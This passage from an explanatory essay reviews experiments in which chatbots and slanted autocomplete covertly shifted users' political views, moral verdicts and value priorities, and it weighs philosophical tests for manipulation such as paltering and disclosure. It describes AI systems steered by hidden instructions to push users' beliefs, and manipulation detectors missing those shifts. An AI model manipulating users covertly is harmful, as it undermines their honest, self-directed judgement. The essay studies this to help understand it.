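In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a budget, discussed the chatbot's feedback and submitted a final version. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot moved 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and 2.7 from welfare, and gave most of that to veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal one took 6.6 points from public safety and gave 5 more to education. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion in this task, so its influence was less hidden than in the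 first.

Fisher and colleagues found no clear difference in the persuasion techniques the three versions used. All three relied heavily on appeals to values, appeals to authority, oversimplified consequences and repetition. They differed in which aspects of the budget they emphasised. The conservative version focused on the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one on an equitable society and vulnerable residents. A participant could accept all of this as true and still be swayed in how they divided the budget, much as the congestion-charge user was swayed when the assistant kept returning to clean air.

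About 54% of the people who used a biased version recognised the bias, but the researchers detected no protective effect from recognising it. This is weaker evidence than the failed warnings in the autocomplete experiment, because people were not randomly assigned to notice the bias and the groups were small. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed somewhat less affected, but only in a few of the comparisons.

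### Hidden aims in everyday advice

Political topics put some people on their guard. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied personal questions instead, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. The 1,035 British and American participants each chose a question and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that would harm the user, such as getting them to spend more money or depend on the chatbot. In others the hidden aim was meant to benefit the user, and in some there was no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

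Across all of these conversations, ratings changed by nearly 16 points on average, counting changes in either direction. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of large changes made up much of the average.

The researchers wanted to know whether anyone could tell from a transcript how much a belief had changed. They first tried existing manipulation detectors, in which a language model reads a conversation and scores it for things like deception or unfair tactics. Of nine such scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated reliably with the size of the change, and only weakly (0.14). A chatbot can change someone's belief a lot without using manipulative language, so the detectors may well be good at spotting such language, as Shen and colleagues point out.

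Next they asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the first rating. The predictions correlated with the real changes at between 0.38 and 0.46, much better than the detectors' results, but they were poor in absolute terms. GPT-4o, the most accurate, was off by about 14 points on average. Predicting that no belief would change would have been off by about 16, and two of the other models did no better. Telling the models about the participant's personality and background made little difference.

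### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments gave people a slanted assistant and a set topic, and asked for their opinions soon afterwards. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. For eight weeks, 3,160 people had access to a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had an unmodified chatbot and then one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

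Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an open argument.

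This effect is much smaller than the one in the autocomplete experiments, even though it had weeks to build up. Several differences between the studies could explain why.

One difference between the studies is how much slanted material people saw. Everyone in the autocomplete experiments had to write about the chosen topic, with a suggestion ready at nearly every pause. Users of the covert chatbot saw slanted material only if they mentioned an economic policy, which many people may rarely do. If only a tenth of them had done so, and each of those had moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average over the whole group would be the 0.034 that the researchers found. The average would be the same if everybody had moved by that tiny amount. The distinction may not matter much for elections, which depend on the effect on the whole population. But it matters to someone who brings a topic to her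 assistant, as the user did with the congestion charge.

Slanted suggestions can have a large effect when people see them every time they repeat a task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and after each judgement they saw a biased AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about a third of the time. Judging faces is very different from discussing politics, the participants could see the AI's answer plainly, and very few users of an ordinary chatbot would discuss one economic policy 300 times.

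A chatbot that has to stay covert also can't push very hard. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a large effect when researchers told the model to argue for a side, but no detectable effect from ordinary informative conversations about politics. Commercial assistants may lean even less than the models in these experiments. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton University had 167 people put the same political questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), answers that drew on the user's history leaned towards the user's own party by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance.

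The topic probably explains less, because slanted autocomplete also moved people on the death penalty, where many have firm views, and Fisher and colleagues' chatbots moved people away from their own party's side. Still, people may hold firmer views on economic policy than on whether social media is good for society, and the covert chatbot always argued against what its user already thought.

Authorship might matter more. The user could ignore what the covert chatbot said about the policy because it was the chatbot's opinion. Someone using autocomplete writes a statement under her own name, and if self-perception is at work, that gives her a reason to think the statement is her own view. This is still a guess, because none of these experiments compared chatbots with autocomplete on the same topic with the same amount of slanted material.

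The autocomplete experiments also measured opinions shortly after people had written, and nobody has checked whether the shift lasts. If it fades within days, occasional exposure over eight weeks would have little lasting effect. The open conversation's larger effect may also be partly due to when opinions were measured. But if that effect faded over a month as much as it did in the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, which is four times the covert effect.

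The amount of exposure and the timing of the survey probably explain much of the gap, and authorship may explain some of the rest. The eight-week experiment is good evidence against the idea that chatbots are quietly changing the politics of people who mostly use them for other things. It is much weaker evidence about writing assistants, which are present whenever someone puts her opinion into words. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, called the assistants' influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A field experiment that gave people slanted autocomplete in their own email for eight weeks would test whether that influence lasts.

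### Why asking the user does not reveal the influence

Suppose the user finishes her letter with the slanted autocomplete and now supports the charge. If the assistant asks her view, she will sincerely say she supports it. If it asks whether its suggestions influenced her, she will probably say no, as most participants did, and be equally sincere. An assistant that checks whether it is tracking her values by asking her would conclude that it is.

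Asking what she used to think may not help either. At the end of their experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether they had believed social media was good for society before they joined the discussion. They wanted a rough measure of each person's starting point, but the assistant had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, which made them less useful for detecting its influence. Some people may have misremembered their earlier view, and others may have given an answer that matched their present one.

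The follow-up experiment avoided this problem by recording people's opinions weeks before they wrote. An assistant could likewise keep a note of what its user said about the charge before it made any suggestions. But the researchers also had a control group, whose opinions did not move without the slanted suggestions. A single user has no control group. If her letter disagrees with the note, she may have changed her mind because of the autocomplete, or because she talked to a neighbour who takes the bus.

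## Whether a changed view reflects new beliefs or new values

A note of what the user once thought about the congestion charge would show that her view had changed, but not whether she had learned something about the charge or had come to care less about poorer drivers. To find that out, the assistant would need to know her relevant beliefs and values before and after the conversation. Attitude researchers have a simple formula for describing a view in these terms, but few experiments with chatbots have measured the quantities in it.

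### A view as a weighted sum

The formula treats a view as a sum over the considerations that matter to a person. Each consideration contributes its value weight, w, multiplied by the effect she believes the policy would have on it, b:

view = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

She supports the policy if the total is positive and opposes it if the total is negative.

Suppose the user weighs two considerations. She gives clean air a weight of 3 and believes the charge would improve it by 2 points. She gives the cost to poorer drivers a weight of 5 and believes the charge would make that worse by 2 points. The total is (3 × 2) − (5 × 2) = −4, so she opposes the charge.

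Then she learns that exemptions for low-paid workers halve the cost to poorer drivers. That changes the effect on them from −2 to −1, so the total becomes 6 − 5 = +1. Alternatively, she learns nothing new, but the assistant keeps returning to clean air until her weights are 4.5 for clean air and 4 for poorer drivers. The total is then 9 − 8 = +1.

| | Clean air | Cost to poorer drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
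| Before the conversation | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 × (−2) = −10 | −4 |
| After learning of the exemptions | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 × (−1) = −5 | +1 |
| After a change of weights | 4.5 × 2 = 9 | 4 × (−2) = −8 | +1 |

An opinion poll would record the same change in both cases, but the two versions of the user could disagree about the next policy. Suppose the city proposes a parking levy with no exemptions that would improve the air by 2 points and hurt poorer drivers by 2. The user who learned about the exemptions still has her original weights, so she would score the levy at −4 and oppose it. The user whose weights had changed would score it at +1 and support it.

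Political scientists have used this formula since the 1990s to separate two kinds of influence. Hopkins and Mummolo (2017) explain in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects* that persuasion changes the considerations a person has, while framing changes how heavily each one counts. For example, people are more willing to let the Ku Klux Klan hold a rally when they read about it as a matter of free speech rather than public order. They need not have learned anything new about the rally. Hopkins and Mummolo add that a single argument can both persuade and frame.

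### Dividing up a change

If beliefs and weights both change, the change in the total has three parts. (Δ means "change in", and w and b are the values before the conversation.)

Δview = Σ wΔb + Σ bΔw + Σ ΔwΔb

The belief part, Σ wΔb, is how much the view would have changed if only the beliefs had changed. The weight part, Σ bΔw, is how much it would have changed if only the weights had changed. The last part is the interaction between the two changes.

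Suppose the user learns about the exemptions and her weights also shift to 4.5 and 4. Her total is now 9 − 4 = +5, a rise of 9. Either change alone would have raised it by 5, so the belief and weight parts add up to 10, and the interaction is −1. The interaction is negative because good news about poorer drivers matters less to her now that she cares less about them. It can't be attributed to either change alone. A researcher could assign half of it to each, which is the same as averaging over the two possible orders of the changes, but this is only a convention.

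Researchers can't work out a user's beliefs and weights from the total alone. Even if they knew that the cost to poorer drivers contributed −10, they couldn't tell whether that came from a weight of 5 and an effect of −2 or a weight of 10 and an effect of −1. They therefore have to ask about beliefs and weights separately. They also have to compare the weights with one another, because doubling all of them would make the user's view stronger without changing which side she is on.

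### Moral verdicts after a persuasive conversation

One experiment seems at first to show that chatbots change values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight short descriptions of bad behaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a poorly performing relative. After rating each case, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In half the conversations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to discuss the case and push the rating down if it was above 5 or up if it was below 5. In the other half, it discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

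When the chatbot argued for a stricter judgement, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Ratings of the control cases barely changed. The changes over the two weeks after the conversation were small enough to be chance, although the paper's abstract describes the effect as growing over that time.

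The sample was also small, with only 47 people answering the follow-up and just 26 in the comparison for stricter judgements. The lenient shift is harder to interpret because the chatbot pushed down only ratings that started high, and high ratings tend to fall anyway when people answer again. Ratings in control cases that started above 5 had not fallen straight after the conversations, so the chatbot probably caused the initial drop. But they had fallen by the follow-up, so it is less clear how much of the two-week change the chatbot caused.

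More importantly, Teng and colleagues measured verdicts on particular cases. A verdict is a total, like the user's −4 or +1, so a change in either beliefs or values can change it. To encourage leniency, the chatbot's instructions suggested bringing up the pressure a person was under, what they might not have known and whether the harm could be undone. These are largely facts about the case, and a participant who has read one sentence about the manager has to guess them. A participant who decides that the manager was probably under pressure from the company's owner, but minds favouritism as much as ever, could give the same rating as one who has come to mind favouritism less.

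The details suggest the change was fairly narrow. The same people became stricter about some cases and more lenient about others, depending on what the chatbot argued. The overall effect on how much punishment they wanted was no longer detectable after two weeks. If the conversations had lastingly changed how much people cared about fairness, for example, the change would probably show up in most judgements that involve fairness, including those about punishment.

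### Value priorities after a neutral conversation

A second experiment measured something much closer to value weights. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that people had posted online. In one, the poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then filled in part of a standard questionnaire about values. The questionnaire describes people who care about various things, such as success or the welfare of others, and respondents rate how much each person is like them on a scale from 1 to 6.

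AI was involved only in the second dilemma. Three quarters of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner" that helps the user reason, and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from that person's scores. The adjusted scores measured how important each group of values was relative to the others. The researchers then compared values concerning a person's own interests, such as achievement and independence, with values concerning other people, such as tradition and caring for others.

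Compared with reading the text, talking to a model shifted people towards personal values by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. On the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero.

Most of the shift came from higher ratings for success and status. Raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell, but concern for others became relatively less important because other ratings rose. In the congestion-charge example, this is more like clean air rising from 3 to 4.5 than the cost to poorer drivers falling from 5 to 4. Rahman and colleagues suspect the models passed on the individualist leanings that other researchers have found in the models' answers. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

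The result suggests that an assistant may change its user's values even when it doesn't take sides. But the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the shift may have come from the extra time people spent thinking. The researchers also did not score which option participants recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift changed anyone's advice.

Teng and colleagues measured participants' verdicts but not the weight they gave to different considerations, while Rahman and colleagues measured only the weights. Neither team asked participants what they believed about the facts of each case, so neither could separate changes in beliefs from changes in values.

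### A persuasion game with recorded values

An experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) came closer to distinguishing new beliefs from new values, because it recorded both what people valued and which facts they heard. Participants called targets chose between three policy proposals. In a game about AI policy, for instance, each proposal could affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. Targets had said in an earlier survey whether they wanted each of these to increase or decrease. A persuader, either another participant or OpenAI's reasoning model o3, tried to persuade the target to choose one of the proposals. The persuader knew all the proposals' effects, while the target knew only some.

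Moore and colleagues used each transcript to work out what a simulated target would have chosen. This target had the person's stated values, never changed them, and responded only to the facts the persuader revealed. o3 succeeded in 66% of its games with people but would have persuaded the simulated target in only 12%. Human persuaders succeeded in 45% of their games and would have persuaded the simulated target in 4%. The researchers conclude that persuaders were probably changing how much weight their targets gave to each effect.

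Most of the gap probably has little to do with changed values. In an earlier version of the game, targets acted out values that the researchers had assigned to them, and they earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. They had little reason to change what they valued, yet the gap for o3 was already 49 percentage points, compared with 54 when targets used their own values. For human persuaders, it was 34 points in the earlier version and 41 in the later one. Part of the gap may arise because the simulated target kept its first choice whenever two proposals came out equal, while people could side with the persuader without losing anything.

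The survey also didn't record how strongly the targets valued each thing, because the researchers reduced every answer to "likes", "is indifferent to" or "dislikes". With this coding, the congestion-charge user's weights of 3 and 5 would both become 1. Her total would be 0 instead of −4, and her later shift to 4.5 and 4 would not show up.

This may help explain why the researchers had to exclude 224 of the 370 completed games. In those games, the target's first choice, made before the persuader said anything, did not match the one their survey answers implied. If a measure of someone's values can't explain their initial view, it can't reliably explain why that view later changed.

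### When a fact changes a weight

Better surveys would help, but separating beliefs from weights has other problems. One is that mentioning a fact can make its subject seem more important. Suppose the assistant accurately tells the user that traffic fumes around the city's schools are worse than she thought. She now believes the charge would improve the air by 3 points instead of 2, which raises her total from −4 to −1 and leaves her opposed. But thinking about the schoolchildren also makes her care more about clean air, raising its weight from 3 to 4. Her total is now 12 − 10 = +2, and she supports the charge. The accurate information changed her mind only because it also changed how much weight she gives to clean air.

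The answer also depends on which considerations a researcher puts on the list. Suppose the list had included children's health, to which the user had always given a weight of 6, though she didn't think the charge would affect it. When she hears about the schools, she comes to believe the charge would improve children's health by 1 point. That adds 6 to her total, which again goes from −4 to +2, but now the whole change comes from her beliefs.

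Both descriptions fit the same conversation. A researcher who adds to the list after the conversation can nearly always find a fixed value of the kind in the objection Ammann considered. The researcher can avoid this by asking the user before the conversation what matters to her. If she already cared about children's health, the second description is right.

### Words that describe and judge at once

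Some words people use to give their reasons don't divide neatly into a belief and a weight. The user might say, for example, that the charge is unfair. Philosophers say that words such as "unfair", "cruel" and "reckless" express thick concepts, because they both describe and evaluate.

Suppose the assistant points out that drivers already impose fumes and delays on bus passengers without paying for them, and the user stops thinking of the charge as unfair. A survey might find that she cares about fairness as much as before but now believes the charge is fairer, which would count as a change of belief. She has learned something about who is harmed by driving, but she has also started comparing drivers with bus passengers instead of comparing rich drivers with poor ones, and figures from the city could not settle which comparison matters more.

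Researchers can ask about plainer facts instead, such as how many low-paid workers would pay the charge. This makes the belief part easier to check, but it leaves out some of what she meant by "unfair". Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fully separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept, since a person may need to share the evaluation to see which cases the word covers. If they are right, some changes of view can't be divided exactly into new beliefs and new values.

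### Weights that last only as long as a decision

Weights can also change when nobody is trying to influence them. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to imagine choosing between two jobs. One had a short commute and a private office, and the other had better pay and more holiday. The students rated how desirable each feature was and how much weight they gave to commute, office, pay and holiday. They did this before they saw the offers, when they chose, and a week later.

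By the time people chose a job, the weight they gave to its drawbacks had fallen from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8. Their desirability ratings had also shifted in favour of that job. Those ratings were back near their original levels a week later, and in a second experiment with 82 students they were back within 15 minutes. The weight on the chosen job's drawbacks was still only 4.75 after a week, so it may not have recovered, though the group was small. *The Elasticity of Preferences* describes similar experiments in which people repeated the task six to eight weeks later. Their preferences had returned to near their original levels in between, then shifted again to support whichever option they chose the second time.

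This makes it harder to blame an assistant for a change in weights. Suppose it only corrects the user's belief about the exemptions. As she comes to support the charge, she may give less weight to the cost to poorer drivers simply because that makes the decision easier. A survey taken right afterwards would then show new weights, even though the assistant had only supplied a fact.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish the priorities that are active while someone makes a judgement from their broader ranking of values, which usually changes over years. This distinction fits their experiment, in which the shift faded. Short-lived shifts can still do harm, because the active priorities best predict what a person chooses at that moment. If the user sends the city her consultation reply ten minutes after the conversation, it will be based on priorities she may no longer have by the evening. Some shifts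 last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that still had a detectable effect on people's reported values four weeks later.

A new weight may also apply to only one issue. Hopkins and Mummolo had about 3,300 Americans read arguments about terrorism, crime, health care or economic policy, then asked how much the government should spend on each issue and on fighting poverty. Each argument had its largest effect on its own issue or a closely related one, and only the arguments about crime and health care had a detectable effect on a related issue. So the user whose weights changed during the conversation about the congestion charge might still oppose the parking levy. In that case, the assistant would have changed how much weight she gives poorer drivers in one decision, but not how much she cares about them in general.

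### What a study would have to measure

To tell whether a conversation corrected people's beliefs or reshaped their values, researchers would start before the conversation. They would ask people which considerations matter to them, how much each one matters, how they expect a policy to affect each, and what they think of the policy overall. They could then check whether the sum of the expected effects, weighted by importance, predicts each person's overall view. If it doesn't, they would need a better list of considerations or better questions before trying to explain any change.

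It is easier to ask people about their beliefs than about how much weight they give each consideration. In one part of Moore, Goodman and colleagues' *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 76 people rated the claim they would discuss with an AI and several related beliefs, before and after the conversation. To measure the weights, researchers could ask people to make trade-offs, such as how much dirtier the air would have to get before they would accept an extra pound a week in costs for low-paid drivers. Their answers would put the considerations on a common scale, which "likes" and "dislikes" do not.

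The study would also need to assign people at random to at least three groups. One would talk to an assistant that corrects a mistaken belief, and another to an assistant that stresses some considerations without supplying new facts. A third would spend the same time deciding without an assistant, because deciding can change weights by itself. If weights shifted further in the second group than in the third, the assistant probably caused the difference. Asking everyone again some weeks later would show whether the new weights lasted, and asking about a policy similar to the parking levy would show how widely they applied.

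In a simpler test, the researchers could take the new fact away by asking people who now support the charge whether they would still support it if the city dropped the exemptions. The user would return to −4 and oppose it if she had kept her original weights, but would stay at +1 if her weights were now 4.5 and 4. An assistant could ask a single user this question without a control group. If she still supports the charge, the exemptions aren't the only reason for her changed view, but her weights may have shifted because she was making a decision rather than because of anything the assistant stressed.

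Even a perfect split between belief changes and value changes would not show whether the user had been corrected, because false beliefs affect the formula's result in the same way as true ones. If the assistant had invented the exemptions, the user would still have gone from −4 to +1 with her weights unchanged. A researcher would have to look up the city's rules to tell whether she had been corrected.

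## Judging a change by how it was brought about

Most people would say that an assistant wronged the user if it invented the exemptions for low-paid workers. They would be judging how it changed her mind, whatever view she ended up with.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give a practical reason for judging persuasion by its process. Its effects are hard to judge in general, because an assistant that persuades people to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight. People agree much more widely that manipulation is wrong. Judging the process also helps when values change. Once the user cares less about poorer drivers, the change may be good by her new values but bad by her old ones, and it is unclear which we should use. Ammann argues that we can still ask whether the change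 came about properly.

### True claims and a true picture

The simplest test is whether every claim the assistant made was true. A user with false information can reason well and still support a policy that goes against her values. Anyone with the city's figures can apply this test, and people who do will usually agree.

A test for manipulation that only checks whether the assistant said anything false misses paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. For example, an assistant might mention a discount for low-paid drivers but not that hardly any of them qualify. The test is also too strict about honest mistakes. If the city published a wrong figure and the assistant repeated it in good faith, the assistant misinformed the user but didn't manipulate her.

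A better test is whether the assistant gave a true overall picture, taking into account what it left out. The misleading discount fails this test. But no assistant can mention everything, and which omissions matter depends partly on what the user values. Leaving out who pays is a serious omission for a user who cares most about poorer drivers, but it may not be for one who cares only about getting to work on time.

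An assistant can also pressure a user without misleading her. Suppose it describes the charge fairly, but every time she opens the assistant, it adds that her neighbours will think less of her if she opposes the charge. This is true, and eventually she gives in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) notes that people commonly count peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail as manipulation, although none of them has to involve deception.

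### Influence that works through reasons

The neighbours' disapproval is not evidence of whether the charge is a good policy, so El-Sayed and colleagues would probably not call this rational persuasion, which they define as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to impair how people make decisions. They hold that only manipulation does harm through the way it influences people. Rational persuasion can still have bad results, just as someone might give a child a nutritious meal for good reasons, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it.

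Many people describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but "bypasses reason" is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several versions. If the person's reasoning must play no part at all, as in popular accounts of subliminal advertising, then hardly any real tactic qualifies, since even someone who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about what to do. If the person must be unaware of the influence, the definition leaves out nagging, which people usually notice. If any influence other than argument counts, the definition includes graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule, and dressing up for a job interview. Treating fitting emotions as reasons would exclude the pictures, but then we would need to know which emotions are fitting.

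Noggle's own proposal from 1996 is more useful for the congestion charge case. He suggested that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. A person's attention falls short if she dwells on something less relevant to her choice. The point about attention fits the second history, in which the assistant kept returning to clean air.

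But whether clean air got too much attention depends on how much clean air matters, and the conversation changed the user's view of that. One solution is to use the weights she gave each concern beforehand. She gave more weight to poorer drivers than to clean air, so a conversation almost entirely about air was lopsided by her own standards. However, this rule would also count against a friend with asthma who spends an evening explaining how the city's air affects him.

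El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may present solid evidence about exercise and also shame clients about their bodies. They add that an argument isn't rational persuasion if the listener can't understand its language or technical terms. The same reasoning might apply to speed. Listeners in the conspiracy experiments who couldn't weigh the model's claims as fast as it made them may have responded partly to the number of claims.

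### Disclosing the method and the aim

Some philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it is hidden. Alan Strudler, for example, says a plan is manipulative if it works only because the target doesn't know about it. This suggests asking whether an assistant could still influence the user if it told her what it was doing and why. Paltering fails this test. If the assistant admitted it was leaving out how few drivers qualify for the discount, she would ask how many do.

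Accurate debunking passes this test, since it worked about as well when participants knew that the model aimed to change their minds. But slanted autocomplete passes too, because warning people about the bias didn't reduce its effect. An influence that people cannot resist even when they know about it is, if anything, more worrying.

It is therefore better to ask whether the developer would be willing to disclose how the assistant changes users' views and why. A company that secretly slanted its autocomplete presumably would not be. But openness is not enough by itself. A teenager who nags for a new phone is open about the method and aim, but nagging is still a bad way to change someone's mind.

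Some harmless influence would also fail this test. A host might ask a shy guest about his garden to put him at ease, but explaining why he asked would spoil the effect. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen considers much of this everyday tact manipulative and sees nothing wrong with it.

### Freedom to question, resist and reverse

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, another post in the series, Ammann calls a change of values illegitimate if something removes or seriously impedes the person's ability to determine the change for herself and correct its course.

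Ammann's main examples are people who come to love jazz. The first person suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and could stop whenever he liked. The second joins a cult that worships jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same new value, but only the second case seems objectionable. A third person becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system shows them a lot of videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Nobody forced them to watch, but they did not set out to explore jazz either, and the platform may have made it harder to stop.

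A change can be illegitimate even if nobody means any harm. Ammann imagines an assistant that gets better at satisfying its user by narrowing his tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. This makes his wishes easy to predict but impoverishes his values.

On Ammann's account, an assistant can wrong a user by locking in his values as well as by manipulating them. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a summary of the argument for a 2023 workshop, Ammann asks that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. For example, an assistant that suggests hobbies according to the values a person already has may leave him little chance of discovering something new to care about. Ammann draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should protect their freedom to change their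 minds.

One reader objected in the comments that people absorb the values of every new social group they join, mostly without deliberating, and that this usually seems fine. The same reader doubted that choosing a change freely makes it legitimate. Suppose someone accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him slightly more murderous, and therefore more willing to take the next one. He ends up with terrible values even though he chose to take every pill.

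Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop halfway. If a person approves of crossing now, and would still approve if she knew more, it seems odd to object that she can't turn back. Ammann acknowledged the strength of this argument, but replied that we don't know what a better-informed version of a person would approve of, or even whether there is only one such version. Ammann would rather miss some good changes than risk much worse ones. This caution is sensible for systems with millions of users, but it doesn't show that the person on the bridge has been wronged.

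A third commenter, responding to the post on recommendation systems, argued that these systems don't necessarily make people more predictable. Clickbait can win a click now and make someone's later behaviour harder to predict. The commenter thought the greater danger was an influence incentive, which could arise even in a system built by a wholly benevolent company, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate. As a safeguard, the commenter suggested judging the system against a no-assistant baseline, meaning what the person would have valued without it. This limits the damage, but the commenter admitted that it could also rule out improvements that only the assistant would have brought about. Ammann basically agreed, and added that the pressure to make people predictable comes partly from the economic setting in which companies use these systems.

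Slanted autocomplete reveals a weakness in Ammann's test, because the freedom to resist an influence does little for a user who doesn't notice it. Users seem to have full control, since they can delete any suggestion, argue with it or turn the program off, but opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions.

### Whether the assistant would have argued the other way

A user who can't check an assistant's claims could ask whether it would have argued the opposite if the evidence had supported it. For example, if the city's figures had shown that most of the drivers were low-paid workers, would it have told her? This question applies the idea of tracking to facts instead of values.

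The test fits a common view of manipulation. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as tools, so a bad reason serves them as well as a good one. A paltering assistant treats true statements in much the same way. If the evidence changed, it would keep its conclusion and pick different true statements to support it.

But accurate debunking also fails this test, at least as the researchers carried it out in 2024, because they told the model to argue against whatever theory a participant named, including the few that were true. GPT-4o with the truth instruction did a little better in the later experiments, since it sometimes argued against a theory it was supposed to promote.

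The people who gave up false theories in 2024 do not seem to have been wronged. They heard good evidence, and it was still good evidence even though the model presenting it had been told to argue. A defence lawyer would argue just as hard for a guilty client, but if she produces a train ticket that proves her client was in another city, the ticket still counts. The test therefore shows how far to trust the arguer when nobody can check the argument, and it matters much less once someone has checked it.

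It is also of little use for judging value weights, which no evidence could settle. One practical advantage is that a developer can give the assistant altered figures and see whether its advice changes, even though a user can't rerun her conversation with different facts.

### Applying the tests to four cases

Here is how the tests apply to the accurate conversations about conspiracy theories, the misleading remark about the discount, the slanted autocomplete, and the neutral "thinking partner" that shifted people towards personal values.

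| | Accurate debunking | Paltering | Slanted co-writing | Neutral partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim is true | Passes | Passes | Can pass | Probably passes |
| The overall picture is true | Passes | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Works through reasons | Passes | Disputed | Probably fails | Unclear |
| Developer would disclose method and aim | Passes | Fails | Fails | Had no aim to disclose |
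| User can question, resist and reverse | Passes | Only if she suspects an omission | Only if she notices the influence | Only if she notices the shift |
| Would have argued the other way on other evidence | Fails | Fails | Fails | Took no side |

Whether paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, is an acceptable way to change a user's view depends on what it means to work through reasons. The user reasoned well from what the assistant told her, so the assistant did not bypass her reasoning. But El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresenting information as manipulation and include cherry-picking among the methods they warn about. Their view seems better, because the assistant used her good reasoning to lead her to a false conclusion.

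Slanted co-writing is easier to judge. Two of the tests don't clearly catch it, because a single suggestion can be true and easy to reject. But hundreds of suggestions slanted the same way give a one-sided picture, and the developer has hidden the slant.

None of the tests settles the case of the neutral partner, which shifted people's priorities even though the researchers had told it not to take sides.

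Philosophers disagree about whether a system can manipulate people when nobody intended it to. Some say that manipulation requires intent, which would mean the neutral partner did not manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Michael Klenk's view that manipulators are negligent, in that they influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. On that view, a developer with no idea that its model shifts people's priorities has a better excuse than one that has seen the experiment and releases the model without checking.

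The developer might reply that any conversation partner would shift people's priorities somehow. The encyclopedia gives a good counterexample to this kind of defence. A man on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the developer couldn't excuse a deliberate shift by saying that some shift was inevitable.

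A company that wants to do the right thing is a harder case. It would have to decide how much a good thinking partner should shift people's views, and in which direction. It could compare using the assistant to reading a text or to talking to a friend, and the answer may depend on which it picks. Testing for deception, pressure or hidden aims won't determine which comparison is right.

Even a clear failure doesn't always mean that an influence was wrong overall. The encyclopedia imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. An honest way to help her would have been better, but if there was none, he may still have been right to act. Assistants have less need of this excuse, because a company can plan for such cases. An assistant that manipulates people whenever it thinks it knows best would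 also be hard to trust.

### What developers tell their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave, and both documents contain versions of these tests.

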